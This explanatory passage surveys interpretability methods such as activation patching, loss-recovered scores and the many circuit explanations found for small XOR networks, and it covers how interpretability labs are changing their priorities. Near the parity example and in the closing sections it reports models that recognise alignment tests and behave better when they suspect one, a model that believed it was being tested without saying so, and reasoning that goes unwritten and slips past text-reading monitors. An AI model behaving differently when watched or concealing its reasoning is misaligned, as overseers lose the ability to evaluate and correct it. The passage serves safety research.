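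Activation patching avoids such extreme values by copying activity from a run on another input. Suppose a network predicts the parity of three bits, and a researcher thinks it first computes the parity of the first two. On the input 011, that intermediate parity is 1, and the final answer is 0. On 110, the intermediate parity is 0. The researcher runs the network on 011, but replaces the activity thought to hold the intermediate parity with the corresponding activity from a run on 110. If the researcher is right, the network will combine an intermediate parity of 0 with the third bit, 1, and answer 1.

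*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a score for such tests called intervention interchange accuracy. The same swaps are made in the network and in the proposed algorithm, and the score is the fraction of swaps after which their outputs match. In the parity example, a part of the network with no influence on the output would still score 0.5 on random inputs, because half of the swaps replace the intermediate parity with the same value and so don't change the algorithm's output either. A score therefore has to be compared with what an irrelevant part would get.

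Patching has also worked on large models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a closely related intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, it behaved badly in roughly 8% of tests. This change is much better evidence than a successful probe that the model uses the concept of being tested. However, subtracting any large enough direction can disrupt a model, so a fair comparison would subtract an unrelated direction of the same size.

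More subtly, a swap can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one neuron is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. A second neuron can change the verb, but it stays at 0 for both kinds of subject. A researcher looking for a direction whose activity changes the verb might find one that weights the two neurons equally.

Before the swap, the singular run has activity (−1, 0) and the plural run has (1, 0). Copying the plural run's value along the mixed direction changes the singular run's activity to (0, 1). The second neuron is now on, although it was off in both original runs, and the verb changes to "are". The swap seems to show that the network uses this direction to choose the verb, but neither neuron determines the verb in normal operation.

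Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this kind of illusion. Critics of one patching method said such dormant pathways could make it misrepresent how a network works. The method's defenders replied in part that its explanations were still useful for predicting and controlling the network. Both sides can be right, but only the critics' point is relevant to whether the network ordinarily uses an abstraction.

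### Scoring an explanation by the loss it recovers

Probes and swaps test one proposed concept at a time. Researchers who try to explain a larger part of a network often replace that part with their explanation and measure the loss again. One common kind of explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activity as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. The usual score, called loss recovered or loss explained, is

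score = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explanation) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, and removing all the activity at one layer raises it to 13. If the explanation gives a loss of 3, it recovers 10 of the 11 nats, for a score of 91%. But the remaining nat is an enormous loss of ability in a language model. The score is high mainly because removing a whole layer's activity almost destroys the network. If the baseline were instead a simple model with a loss of 5 nats, the same explanation would score only 67%.

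Some interpretability researchers therefore prefer to measure how much computation an ordinary model would need in training to match the loss that the explanation gives. By one estimate from 2024, inserting the best sparse autoencoder then available for GPT-4 gave a loss that a model could reach with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation. Most other sparse autoencoders probably did worse.

Even an explanation that scores very close to 100% can miss the abstraction of interest. In the example with losses of 2 and 13, an explanation that missed only the rule worth 0.0002 nats would score 99.998%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a figure with the same problem. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that they could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in certain layers with only a 2.9% rise in loss. This shows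 that the model's predictions on a typical token depend mostly on relatively few neurons. But GPT-4o's loss on OpenAI's code was only 3.2% higher than GPT-4.5's, and those two models differed by 10 points on Anthropic's capability score.

Averages can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a network gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in one place and 0.4 in another, while the explanation gives 0.4 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The average losses are identical, so the score is 100%, although the explanation is wrong about both predictions. Comparing the full probabilities token by token would reveal these errors, but even if the probabilities matched, that would not show that the explanation produces them in the same way as the network.

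If people can understand an explanation, and it recovers 99.9% of the loss under strict tests of its details, it probably covers most of what the network learned in training. Those who make this argument accept that the important part could be in the remaining 0.1%. For a rare abstraction, a researcher should calculate the share of loss recovered only on tokens where the abstraction matters.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

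Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation can pass these tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could test every circuit, or subset of its neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, by assigning a gate to every neuron. An assignment was valid if each gate's outputs were consistent with its neuron's activity. Each circuit had 536 valid assignments on average, for a total of 45,543.

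Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. One computes XOR by checking that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether the first bit is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers swapped activity in the network to search for neurons that behaved exactly like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

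As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if their only difference is a connection that does nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But Méloux and colleagues also found the problem in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

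To support a claim about one abstraction, it is enough that every explanation that passes the tests includes that abstraction. This standard is weaker than requiring a unique explanation of the whole network, but the XOR network still fails it for intermediate steps, because both candidate algorithms passed the tests and they reach the same answer by different steps.

Stricter tests might leave fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's activity, with evidence that the parts it leaves out make no difference. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since a rival could be only one neuron larger. Another response is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe the same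 motion in different terms.

In some networks, more than one description may be correct. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One part of the model looks up facts about elephants, and another uses size to predict what will fit through a door. The first part is simpler to explain if the model's activity is described as a list of animals, and the second is simpler if it is described as a list of attributes. The model uses both kinds of concept, so neither list is the only real one.

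### What interpretability could deliver by December 2026

Researchers disagree about how close they are to completely explaining a large model. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the prospects are much better than the field had believed. When researchers first studied the last layer of an early image classifier, they could make sense of almost none of its neurons. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and flaws in the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in far larger models are now understandable too. Recognising what each neuron responds to is only the first step towards knowing how the neurons combine to make a prediction.

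The two largest teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain everything. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact, but that this has proved difficult and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

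This is urgent partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A monitor that reads only a model's text could therefore miss more of what the model is doing, so Anthropic wants monitors that read the model's internal activity.

Translating that activity into ordinary language has proved easier than explaining the whole mechanism. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training for accurate reconstruction improves the descriptions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus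 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description means what it appears to mean. The two models could use a phrase to encode something other than its ordinary meaning, since the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that people will interpret correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

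According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate a model's activity into text, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic's investigators also use interpretability to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. That requires evidence about one concept in one episode, which is much easier to get than a full account of the abstractions a model has learned.
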